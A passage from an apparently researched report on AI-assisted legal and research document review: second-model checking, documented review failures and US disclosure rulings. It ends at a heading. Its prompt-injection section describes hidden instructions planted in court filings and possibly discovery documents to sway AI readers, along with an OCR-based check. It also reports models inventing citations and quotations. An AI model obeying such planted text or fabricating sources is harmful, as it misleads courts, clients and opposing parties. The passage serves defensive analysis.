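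Summaries may not save much time either. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the important passages in the original reduced their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is only one experiment with 2024 technology, but highlights are clearly better for checking because the reader sees the surrounding text and may notice a qualification in the next sentence.

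*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the statistics of document review do not apply to generated text, because a generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample. This is right about any one summary, but a firm that produces thousands could test the process on a random selection if lawyers first listed what each summary should include.

Some developers want a model to do that listing. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) describes a method developed at the contract-software company Robin AI with colleagues at Amazon. A model splits an answer about a contract into separate points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important points that are missing. The method then calculates recall from the correct and missing points.

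The idea is good, but the grades were not reliable enough to replace a lawyer's. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another old model, their correlation with lawyers' scores for relevance and completeness was 0.37 on the company's own contracts and 0.35 on a public set, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When rounded, the grades matched the lawyers' for 35% of answers on the public set, compared with 45% for a standard grading method that tended to give every answer nearly full marks.

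### Using a second model as the checker

A second model is much cheaper than a second lawyer, and the arithmetic looks excellent at first. Suppose a collection has 10,000 relevant documents, and each of two models misses 5% of them. The team keeps any document that either model marks relevant, so it loses only those that both miss:

Missed by both = missed by the first model × share of those that the second also misses

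If the two models' errors are independent, the second model misses 5% of the 500 documents that the first one missed, or 25, and recall rises from 95% to 99.75%. The second model helps less if the two tend to miss the same documents.

| Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses | Documents lost, out of 10,000 | Recall of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 99.75% |
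| 20% | 100 | 99% |
| 50% | 250 | 97.5% |
| 80% | 400 | 96% |
| 100% | 500 | 95% |

Two very different models can still miss many of the same documents. If text-conversion software has garbled the scans of 400 out of 10,000 relevant documents (4%), both models will miss those 400. Vague instructions can also cause shared misses, because both models may interpret the request in the same narrow way.

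The rule for combining the models' answers also affects the number of errors. Suppose the collection also has 90,000 irrelevant documents and each model wrongly accepts 5% of them, independently of the other. Keeping every document that either model accepts nearly doubles the false alarms, from 4,500 with one model to 8,775. Keeping only the documents that both accept cuts the false alarms to 225 but raises the number of relevant documents lost from 500 to 975.

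A team might try to estimate the missing documents from how often the models agree. Biologists use a similar method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to documents, the formula is:

Estimated total = found by the first model × found by the second ÷ found by both

If the models' errors are independent, each model finds 9,500 documents and both find 9,025, which gives the correct estimated total of 10,000. If half the errors overlap, both models find 9,250 and the estimate falls to about 9,757. Together the models found 9,750 different documents, so the team would conclude that it had lost about 7 when it had lost 250. As the models share more errors, they agree more often and the result looks better.

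*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested pairs of models on two finished systematic reviews. In one arrangement, Grok 4 Fast screened each abstract, then GPT-5 nano reviewed it along with Grok's decision and confidence. The table shows how many of the studies in the final reviews the two models found when approval from either was enough. Both models are now out of date.

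| | First review (821 abstracts) | Second review (7,741 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies to find | 63 | 71 |
| Grok 4 Fast alone | 58 | 31 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 62 | 10 |
| The pair | 63 | 31 |

Grok and GPT-5 nano together found every relevant study in the easier review. In the harder one, they found no more than Grok had alone and missed 40 studies. GPT-5 nano was a weak checker there, but it should have found five or six of those 40 if its errors had been independent of Grok's. Showing it Grok's decision may have made it less independent, so a team that wants an independent second opinion should hide the first one, as reviewers do in a blind sample.

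The results also varied between runs. GPT-5 mini alone found 57 of the 71 studies, but when it went first in a pair with Grok, the pair found only 39. The pair kept every study that either model accepted, so GPT-5 mini must have made different decisions in that run. Two reviews are too few to estimate a typical overlap.

Other work suggests that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used models to grade arguments and found that the leading ones agreed strongly, especially those from the same family. The models could agree that a response was convincing even when the evidence did not support it. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven model judges, and no method they tried for combining the judgments significantly improved the panel's accuracy.

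*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, shows how errors shared by two models could enter a real project. DeepSeek and Mistral models screened the abstracts separately, and people examined disagreements and borderline cases. This saves people time, but they would not have seen a relevant study that both models firmly rejected. The review warns that models can agree closely with each other and much less with people. Having people check a random sample of the joint rejections would address this.

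A second model can also act as a critic that looks for faults in the first model's answer. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming and logic problems, where software could determine the correct answer. A critic helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. It is unknown whether this would hold for contracts or medical papers, but a single critique that cites the overlooked clause would take little effort to try.

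AI critics also raise false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so a lawyer would have to dismiss roughly three false warnings for every two real ones. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and all the models struggled with subtle errors.

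A model and a person may share fewer errors, since they often go wrong for different reasons. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend using models to check human screening decisions, as well as having people check the models' decisions. In their software-engineering reviews, the models flagged several studies that people had misjudged and the reviews might otherwise have missed.

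## Documented failures

Researchers know where the errors are in an experiment, but an error in ordinary work becomes public only if somebody notices it and a court, an official body or a journalist writes about it.

As of early December 2026, no public ruling appears to describe a generative AI review that missed responsive documents or released privileged ones. Baker McKenzie's *Early court approval for AI document review* (2026) treats *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, from July, as one of the first rulings on such reviews. The cases below about missed, excessive or wrongly released productions therefore involve older TAR, keyword rules or a lawyer's mistake with review software. The documented failures of generative AI mainly involve invented sources and text that people planted for it to read.

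### Relevant documents that went missing

*BCBSM v. Walgreen*, a federal lawsuit in Illinois, is the most detailed recent case of omission. A group of health insurers accused the pharmacy chain Walgreens of fraud and deceptive trade practices, and had to hand over their own documents. According to Boehning and Toal's *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (2026), the insurers began training a TAR model in October 2021. They applied it to nearly three million documents, and people then reviewed about 103,000 of them. In August 2022 the insurers told the court that their production, which contained fewer than 18,000 documents, was "substantially complete".

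Walgreens had reason to doubt this because some of the same insurers had produced 140,000 responsive documents in a related lawsuit against CVS, another pharmacy chain. Those documents came from the same custodians and matched the search terms agreed for the Walgreens case. In November, Walgreens identified specific documents from the CVS case that the insurers had not produced. The insurers admitted that their model had scored these documents too low to reach the cut-off of 64 points, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026).

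The insurers loosened the model, produced over 280,000 more documents and in March 2023 again said they were finished. Two months later the court appointed Maura Grossman, a researcher whose validation methods appear throughout this field, as special master (an outside expert who investigates on the court's behalf). Under her supervision, Walgreens coded samples of the insurers' documents using the insurers' original definition of responsiveness, and the insurers retrained their model on those decisions. By February 2025 this process had found another 77,003 responsive documents.

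| Date | Event | Documents produced or identified so far | Share of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Insurers first declare completion | under 18,000 | under 5% |
| March 2023 | Insurers declare completion again | about 298,000 | about 79% |
| February 2025 | Court-ordered repair ends | about 375,000 | 100% |

The last column is only a rough guide to recall. Some of the 280,000 documents may not have been responsive, and other responsive documents may still be missing. Walgreens also acted as the reference reader in the final stage, and as the insurers' opponent it was hardly neutral. The insurers accused it of marking too much as responsive, but the judge disagreed. Even so, 79% would count as fairly high recall in most studies of document review, and here it meant leaving out more than 77,000 documents.

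Judge Virginia Kendall found several causes. The insurers had narrowed their criteria for responsiveness partway through, made simple arithmetic errors and failed to manually review the more than 500,000 documents they had kept out of the TAR process. Boehning and Toal conclude that the technology was not to blame. That is mostly right, but the model probably made the human mistakes harder to see. If reviewers apply a definition that is too narrow, the software learns it and gives low scores to documents like those they wrongly excluded, so nobody reads them.

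The insurers had estimated how many responsive documents the collection contained, and their first production held less than a tenth of that number. They could have caught the problem quickly by comparing the two figures, without opening any of the set-aside documents.

In January 2026 the court awarded Walgreens nearly $400,000 for the cost of its first motion. Walgreens had asked for $4.1 million to cover the full cost of uncovering and fixing its opponents' omissions, so by its own figures it paid most of that cost itself. Wood (2026) reports in *Late Emails Undercut BCBS Pricing Suit, Walgreens Says* that Walgreens asked for sanctions again in July, alleging that one insurer and its subsidiary had failed to produce key emails. If Walgreens is right, even a search supervised by a leading expert missed some important documents.

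### Irrelevant documents let through

A review can also fail by handing over too many documents. *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (D.D.C. 2018) describes a production by United Airlines, which passengers had accused of conspiring with other carriers. The two sides agreed that United would use technology-assisted review (TAR) with an estimated recall of at least 75%, and aim higher if it could do so with "a reasonable level of precision". United also had to test the result on a random sample and give the passengers' lawyers the counts.

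One business day before the deadline, United reported recall of 85% and precision of 58% on a control set of documents that people had labelled in advance. It also supplied the counts from the validation sample, from which the passengers' lawyers calculated recall of 97.4% and precision of 16.7%. Only about 600,000 of more than 3.5 million documents were responsive.

If the first pair of figures had been correct, the passengers would have received roughly 900,000 documents, about 520,000 of them responsive. They actually received about 2.6 million more documents than that, of which some 80,000 were responsive, so they had more than 30 extra documents to read for each additional responsive one.

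United took from May until late July to explain the discrepancy. It had misreported the control-set figures, and the correct ones matched the validation sample. By then the passengers' 70 reviewing lawyers could not finish in time. They considered running their own technology-assisted review (TAR) over the production, but concluded that it was unlikely to remove the millions of irrelevant documents.

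United argued that the passengers had always cared more about recall than precision and "got what they bargained for". The argument has some merit, since recall of 97.4% is exceptionally high and the passengers probably lost very little evidence. The judge granted the passengers' request for six more months because she found that they could not have foreseen such a production. She did not decide whether the production itself was reasonable.

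The passengers discovered this error because the irrelevant documents were in their own database and the agreement entitled them to the validation counts. The same counts would have exposed the reverse error, with reported recall of 97.4% and a much lower true figure. Without the counts, the passengers would have noticed only the excess of irrelevant documents.

### Protected material released

In 2017 a lawyer for Wells Fargo released private data about the bank's clients after reviewing only part of a production. According to the law firm Mintz (2017), a former employee, Gary Sinderbrand, was suing his brother for defamation and subpoenaed emails from the bank. An outside vendor searched four mailboxes and found around 2,500 emails. The bank's lawyer, Angela Turiano, then reviewed the results in the vendor's software and marked what was privileged or confidential.

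The software displayed a limited number of documents at a time. In an affidavit quoted by ComplexDiscovery, Turiano said she believed she had the complete set but "only reviewed the first thousand documents". If Mintz's count is right, about 1,500 others went out unread. The documents included names, Social Security numbers and financial details for tens of thousands of the bank's wealthiest clients, according to the New York Times, cited in ABA Journal's *Lawyer's e-discovery error led to release of confidential info*. A later article by Mintz (2017) reports that in July a New York judge temporarily barred Sinderbrand and his lawyers from using the documents further.

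No AI was involved, but an AI reader could easily make the same mistake. A tool that processes only the first part of a long file, or skips files it can't open, may still return results that look complete. The simplest protection is to compare document counts at each stage. If 2,500 documents arrive and the log shows decisions on 1,000, someone should ask what happened to the other 1,500.

A badly written rule caused a larger release in *United States v. McDermott*. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* explains that the investment firm Arena had lent property developer Max McDermott $10 million and suspected him of misusing it. Arena voluntarily gave federal prosecutors more than 22,000 documents, of which over 5,400 were privileged.

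Arena's lawyers had told their vendor to mark a document containing a privilege-related word as not privileged if it also contained one of seven names, including McDermott's and those of his lawyers, presumably because an email exchanged with the other side cannot be confidential. The rule released privileged documents because an email from Arena to its own lawyer about McDermott would also contain his name, and the list even included the name of one of Arena's lawyers.

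Arena learned of the disclosure about a year later, when prosecutors mentioned that McDermott wanted to use some of the documents in a civil case. Arena asked for the documents back within 24 hours. Under US law, privilege can survive an accidental disclosure only if the owner took reasonable steps to prevent it. In August 2026 Judge Arun Subramanian ruled that Arena had not done so, because the flaw in the rule should have been obvious and nobody had manually checked a reasonably large sample. Arena lost its privilege over all of the roughly 5,400 documents.

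A tiny sample would probably have been enough to raise the alarm. About 24.5% of the documents were privileged, so the chance that ten random ones would include at least one privileged document was:

1 − (1 − 0.245)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If a rule is wrong a quarter of the time, a random sample of twenty documents has a more than 99% chance of including at least one error. Sampling is much less reliable for finding a single decisive email. A lawyer who puts the same faulty rule into the instructions for a generative AI review could get the same errors, since the model may apply it to every document.

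Giving documents to an AI reader can be an unauthorised disclosure. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case decided on 2 December 2026. Alan Tillman, who represented himself, had received confidential files from Airbnb under a protective order, which limits what a party may do with its opponent's documents. The order required him to certify safeguards in writing before submitting the files to an AI tool. Without doing so, he gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to the files, and he conceded that it had reviewed an expert's report. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge ruled that giving the agent access to them counted as submission.

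Vendors are starting to offer generative AI for privilege decisions too, so the lack of documented cases may not last. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced legal agents for its AWS Quick workspace and said they could support privilege assessment while lawyers kept control of the decision. Robinson (2026) points out in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* that neither Amazon nor its partner Epiq published an error rate for this work, and without documented cases, buyers cannot estimate one from past failures.

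### Sources described without being read

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department, under a contract worth A$439,000, on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to Paoli (2025) in Fortune, the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

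Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge, an outside academic, with identifying the errors. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes a journalist's enquiry on behalf of a "welfare academic" who had concerns about many of the references. Several of the false references credited real scholars, such as Lisa Burton Crawford, with works they had not written. Someone who knows the field might immediately notice that a book attributed to a colleague does not exist, but most other readers would assume the citation was genuine.

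Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Australian government released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI for two tasks that the firm described as related to publishing:

1. They gave a model a prepared summary of a court case and asked it to shorten the summary further.
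2. They gave a model their source list and draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the required style.

The tools were ChatGPT and Deloitte's MyAssist, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. These models are now long out of date.

Both tasks sound clerical, which may be why they received too little scrutiny. In the first, the model had only a summary, so it could not check anything against the judgment. Deloitte did not specify which task produced the false quotation, but this one is a plausible source. In the second, the instruction to "complete" a citation implied that every gap should be filled. LEXI's designers tried to avoid this problem by letting their model answer "not found".

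Deloitte gave two slightly different accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts may be true if somebody read the text for style without opening the sources.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment. In the corrected version, quoted in Fortune (2025), it maintained that the changes did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true of the findings from the code analysis. But the project compared the system with the law, so a false quotation from a judgment was more than a formatting mistake. Fortune also reported allegations of fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, a million-dollar study for a government in Canada.

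*Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center* is closer to delegated reading in litigation. Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts* reports that in December 2025 a federal court in Mississippi sanctioned a lawyer and his client over a filing that contained AI-generated quotations from depositions, which are sworn pretrial interviews. Exterro, which sells legal software, treats the case as a warning against relying on AI summaries of documents without checking every line. The invented quotations concerned the facts of the dispute, so they could have misled the judge about what a witness had said. They were easy to disprove because both sides normally have the transcript.

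Invented case citations are far more common in the public record than reading errors, but they are mainly writing errors, in which a lawyer asks a model for an argument and files it without looking up the cases it cites. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts at least $145,000 in US penalties for invented citations in the first quarter of 2026. Two matters, one in Oregon and one in a federal appeals court, account for almost $140,000 of this, so the total is a poor measure of how often the mistake happens.

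### Text planted to mislead an AI reader

The cases above were accidents, but people have also tried to exploit AI readers deliberately. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, hoping that a model will obey them. For example, white letters on a white page are invisible to a person but remain in the file's text, which is what most software reads.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a 2026 Connecticut case, the self-represented plaintiff, Matthew Elliott, hid text in his filings that directed any AI system analysing them to favour his side. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge and another* reports that a person found the text after noticing something odd about a filing. No security tool had flagged it. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) reports that the court does not use AI, so the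 text could not have influenced the judge's reading.

Judge Walter Spader sanctioned Elliott anyway. EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side cannot answer. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* adds that he revoked Elliott's right to file electronically.

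Lawyers in Brazil have made similar attempts against AI systems that courts there do use. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two lawyers who hid an instruction in a petition telling the court's software not to challenge it. The court found the text and fined them. In the state of Bahia, another lawyer tried to manipulate a court AI system called Galileu. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that the system detected the attempt, and that the lawyer received a fine and faces further investigation.

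The practice also occurs outside courts. In 2025 journalists found hidden instructions in research manuscripts, apparently aimed at peer reviewers who were using AI. A systematic review team that uses a model to screen papers or extract data from them faces the same risk.

Discovery and due diligence may be more exposed to hidden text than court filings are, because nobody reads most of a large production or data room, whereas a judge or an opponent reads most filings closely. A litigant could hide text in a damaging email, or a seller could hide it in an unfavourable contract, so that the other side's model labels the document unimportant. There appears to be no public case of this, and altering evidence would carry far heavier penalties than Elliott faced. Holland & Hart nevertheless advises lawyers to check discovery material, as well as filings, for hidden text.

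One practical check is to convert each page to an image, use OCR to extract the visible words, and compare them with the text stored in the file. Words that appear only in the stored text are worth reviewing, though many will be harmless, such as old scanning errors or a form's hidden labels. The comparison would also miss an instruction printed visibly in the middle of a 300-page document.

All the attempts described here failed or were discovered. If hidden text causes a model to ignore a document, the result looks like any other "not relevant" label, so the public record would tend to leave out successful attempts.

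### Why case counts cannot give error rates

The number of public failures of any kind depends on three things:

Public cases = errors × share that someone notices × share of those that become public

The table applies this to invented numbers for a tool that omits things four times as often as it fabricates them.

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 400 |
| Share that someone notices | 40% | 1% |
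| Share of those that become public | 50% | 50% |
| Public cases | 20 | 2 |

The documented cases include ten times as many fabrications as omissions. The real ratio is unknown but probably very different, because omissions are harder to notice. Anyone who looks up a false reference can discover that it is false, and recipients can read the privileged or irrelevant documents they receive. The missing documents in *Walgreen* came to light because some of them had already been produced in another lawsuit. In the Vals test, some tools missed a most-favoured-nation clause, and this was noticed only because a person knew that the clause was there.

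Court procedure can keep poor reviews from being documented. The *Schulte* plaintiffs could not investigate LinkedIn's review without pointing to a specific deficiency, a requirement that New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes as settled law. Walgreens could meet such a test because it had the CVS documents. Most litigants have no second copy of their opponent's files, so a poor review may never face a serious challenge or appear in a ruling. The rule reasonably aims to stop parties from running up costs on mere suspicion, but it also makes the lack of rulings against generative AI review weak evidence that the reviews are good.

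Failures can also take years to appear in a published ruling. The insurers in *Walgreen* first declared their production complete in August 2022, and the judge ruled on sanctions in September 2025. At that pace, a serious omission in a review finished this summer would appear in a published ruling in the second half of 2029, and lawyers will have replaced the model several times by then.

The record can also exaggerate problems. Newspapers are more likely to report a mistake if AI was involved, and the OECD's incident monitor includes *Elliott* even though no AI system appears to have acted on the hidden text. No one knows how many reviews went well, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the number of documented failures.

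There seems to be no public case in contract review or systematic reviews in which an AI tool's omission led to a proven loss or a retraction. Deal teams rarely publicise such mistakes, and the best evidence of omissions in systematic reviews comes from repeating finished reviews, such as otto-SR's rerun of 12 Cochrane reviews.

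## Who must be told that AI did the reading

The rules on disclosing that a model did the reading differ widely between lawsuits, systematic reviews and deals. A US litigant usually tells the other side that software will sort the documents, because the two sides have agreed to disclose this, but can often keep the error rates private. The main publishers of systematic reviews expect authors to tell the review's readers that a model was used. Deal lawyers answer mainly to their own client, and there is no settled rule on when they must tell that client that a model read the contracts.

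### What US lawyers certify

The federal rules on producing documents contain nothing about prompts, validation or elusion, as Kelly Twigger points out in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. Twigger is a discovery lawyer whose company, Minerva26, runs a database of discovery rulings. Rule 26(g) does require a lawyer to sign each discovery response to certify that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. A judge must sanction a lawyer who breaks this rule without substantial justification.

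ComplexDiscovery notes that Rule 26(g) has never required lawyers to read every document. If a model reads most of them, the lawyer's inquiry consists largely of writing the instructions, sampling the results and keeping records of both. But the other side can't tell from the lawyer's signature alone whether a person or a model did the reading.

Three rulings by Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, shaped how US courts treat document-review software. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* (2012) he approved technology-assisted review (TAR) for suitable large cases, provided that counsel used a reasonable process with quality control, as Peck (2026) recalls in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) he called it "black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the producing party wanted it. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016) he refused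 to force the city to use TAR, because the party producing the documents was entitled to choose the method.

These rulings left open how much the producing party must reveal about its method. Courts are still split on this when the parties have not agreed to be transparent, as they were at the time of *Rio Tinto* (quoted in Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*).

### The three demands in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

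An ESI protocol is the agreement or order that sets how the parties to a US lawsuit will search, review and produce electronic documents. In *Schulte*, the 2023 protocol required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn disclosed its search strings and its plan to use Relativity aiR. It explained that aiR would make the final decisions, with people checking samples, only after the plaintiffs asked for more information. The search strings had left 204,444 documents for aiR to read.

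The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler for three orders, and she refused all of them in a ruling signed on 30 June. The reasons below come mainly from the long quotations in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026).

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| A ban on using search strings before the model | They had not shown that any string was too narrow, and had raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the strings. Other courts had accepted the same sequence with older TAR. |
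| A run of aiR across all the files of 19 custodians | LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes, at significant cost for processing, hosting and human review. |
| Elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the model | The protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose its use of TAR, and the plaintiffs had identified no specific deficiency. |

Despite the first refusal, Beeler ordered the two sides to discuss the search strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree on specific changes. ComplexDiscovery had found no further order on the strings by early August.

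A larger search would have cost LinkedIn more than the AI reading alone, because it would also have had to convert and host the files. This helps explain the second refusal, even though AI makes reading cheaper. According to ComplexDiscovery, one industry commentator concluded that cheaper machine review had "bought no one a bigger population". The ruling is narrower, because the court weighed the costs in this case and did not hold that falling prices can never change the result.

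Peck calls *Schulte* the first federal ruling to accept generative AI making the final decisions. But the plaintiffs never objected to that use, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute about it. The order also does not bind any other court.

### Why it is hard to prove a gap

Lawyers call the third demand "discovery on discovery", an attempt to find out how an opponent searched for documents rather than what they contain. Courts disfavour it because it usually has little to do with the merits of the case and can be expensive. Beeler quoted a 2024 ruling, *Taylor v. Google*, under which a party must show a "specific deficiency" in the production, and "mere speculation" is not enough.

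This test is nearly circular for an AI review. The best evidence of a deficiency would be responsive documents in the set-aside pile, which only the producing party can open. An elusion estimate would help show whether there are many, but the plaintiffs could not get the estimate until they had shown a deficiency some other way.

Walgreens had such a route in the CVS documents, but most parties have to look for signs of missing documents in the production itself. Suppose employees discussed a secret project only under a code name, and the model labelled all those emails not responsive. The remaining emails might not mention the project at all, so a large omission can be harder to detect than a small one.

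Two days after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the same district took a more generous view of a similar complaint. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber, which was using an older form of TAR. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and described its production as 25% complete. The FTC inferred a total of about 72,000 documents, which it called shockingly low. Uber replied that the 25% excluded Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

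The two sides also disagreed about why Uber had marked only about 10% of the documents responsive. Uber thought its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading the requests too narrowly. Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that "there is no real way to answer that question without data" and ordered Uber to hand over 300 random, non-privileged documents from the seed set that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

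Suppose the FTC finds that 15 of the 300 sampled documents (5%) were responsive after all, and that Uber was right about all of the 10% it marked responsive. The reviewers would have recognised only about 69% of the responsive documents in the seed set, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 80%. The FTC could therefore detect a serious misunderstanding from the sample, but could hardly tell whether recall was 70% or 75%. Uber might also dispute some of the 15, because its opponent's judgments would be the standard for measuring recall.

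Hixson refused the FTC's other request, to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away. The deadline was also part of why he preferred the seed set, since Uber could draw a sample from it before finishing the production.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully. Berman and colleagues point out that Beeler held LinkedIn to the disclosure its protocol required, whereas Hixson allowed a look into the process itself. The FTC also had better grounds for suspicion because it had part of a production and a low rate of responsive documents, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs relied on the number of documents going into the model. Still, the FTC's evidence was also a suspicious number, and Hixson's reason for ordering the sample would apply equally to LinkedIn.

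Generative AI review has no seed set, so the FTC's remedy does not apply to it directly. The closest equivalent would be a random sample of the documents the model set aside. That would be a better test because it would show the model's mistakes, whereas a seed set shows the human decisions used to train a model.

### What the parties can agree in advance

The companies and authors in *James v. Cerebras* chose to share far more. Authors are suing the chip maker Cerebras, alleging that it trained language models on pirated books. In July 2026 the court entered an ESI protocol that the two sides had negotiated, with a separate appendix on AI review. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) and Twigger describe its terms. A party that uses AI to decide what to produce must disclose:

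- the identity and version of each model, and where it runs
- how the party narrowed the collection before the model read it
- which file types the model did not read, and how the party reviewed them instead
- every prompt, with any change marked up and sent within three business days
- how many documents the model placed in each category
- richness, recall, precision and elusion, based partly on a random sample of the documents the model excluded

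People must confirm the model's privilege decisions and check its work for hallucination, oversummarisation and misclassification. A party can withhold a prompt it considers truly proprietary, but must list it and let the opposing lawyers inspect it.

Several of these terms deal with failures that a single recall figure can hide. For example, the list of unread file types would show if a model had skipped every spreadsheet. The version number would show whether the vendor had replaced the model after the party tested it. Twigger wonders whether a party would have to document every software update. An update that only changes a menu would hardly matter, but one that replaces the model could make the earlier test results worthless.

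The protocol also covers combining search terms with AI. According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), an article republished from Minerva26's blog, a party must disclose any plan to do so and compare the results with and without the extra filter. The requesting party can then sample what the filter excluded. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had no right to sample the documents that LinkedIn's search strings removed.

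Twigger finds the validation terms demanding. They require a sample with a 95% confidence level and a two-point margin of error, which takes about 2,400 documents. That is six times as many as are needed for the five-point margin she says many TAR reviews use. If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must discuss it and take corrective measures.

How strict the 3% elusion limit is depends on what share of the collection is responsive. If 20% of the documents are responsive, the model has to find roughly 88% of them to comply, but if only 3% are, it would comply even if it found none. The requirement to report recall is therefore much more important than the elusion limit.

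Both commentators were surprised that Cerebras accepted all this. Twigger's best guess is that the company's law firm, which also defends OpenAI in copyright cases, had learned from those cases that an agreement is cheaper than fighting over every question about AI. She says OpenAI lost most of those fights anyway.

The parties in *EEOC v. Tesla* proposed a less detailed agreement. If either of them replaced lawyers' review with TAR or generative AI, they would negotiate a "statistically sound methodology" for measuring recall later. *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), by TransPerfect Legal, which sells such reviews, also quotes a promise to disclose enough about the tools for the other side to "negotiate on an informed basis". The clause sets no recall target and does not mention prompts.

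A judge may require such disclosures while the protocol is still under discussion, so the ACEDS article goes slightly too far in concluding that a party that failed to negotiate them cannot get them by motion. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a 2025 copyright case in the same district, the defendants' draft protocol did not cover validation. The court held that a protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025). The judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation likewise ordered a broader sample than the defendant had proposed. Asking before the review starts also avoids the difficulty in *Schulte*, because nobody can be expected to identify a gap in the production yet.

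### Whether prompts are private

US law generally protects work product, the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, from disclosure to the other side. Berman and colleagues say that this protection usually covers the written instructions for human reviewers. A prompt for a generative AI review serves the same purpose, so there is a good argument for protecting it too, but courts have not settled the point.

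They have also not decided who may see what the model writes. Relativity aiR gives a rationale for each label, followed by counter-arguments that list assumptions or facts that could change the answer. No lawyer wrote this text, but it may reveal a lot about a lawyer's instructions. The counter-arguments on documents that the model narrowly rejected would be an excellent guide to its mistakes for the requesting party, so the producing party would resist handing them over.

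Expert witnesses have less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution lawsuit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The foundation's expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". Her research assistant had used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to pick out the documents she might need.

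In November 2026 Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose the prompts. He ruled that prompts which determined what Oreskes read were part of the basis for her opinions, and the federal rules require an expert's report to state that basis. The foundation had already said it had not stored its experimental prompts, so it may be unable to comply fully by the 18 December deadline.

The distinction between experts and producing lawyers is reasonable, because an expert asks the court to believe a conclusion and the other side needs to know whether a narrow prompt kept contrary evidence from her. But a narrow prompt can cause the same omission in a production, and the party that receives it may be harmed just as much. Both experts and lawyers should save each prompt with the model version and the date, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later.

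### Should courts compel error rates?

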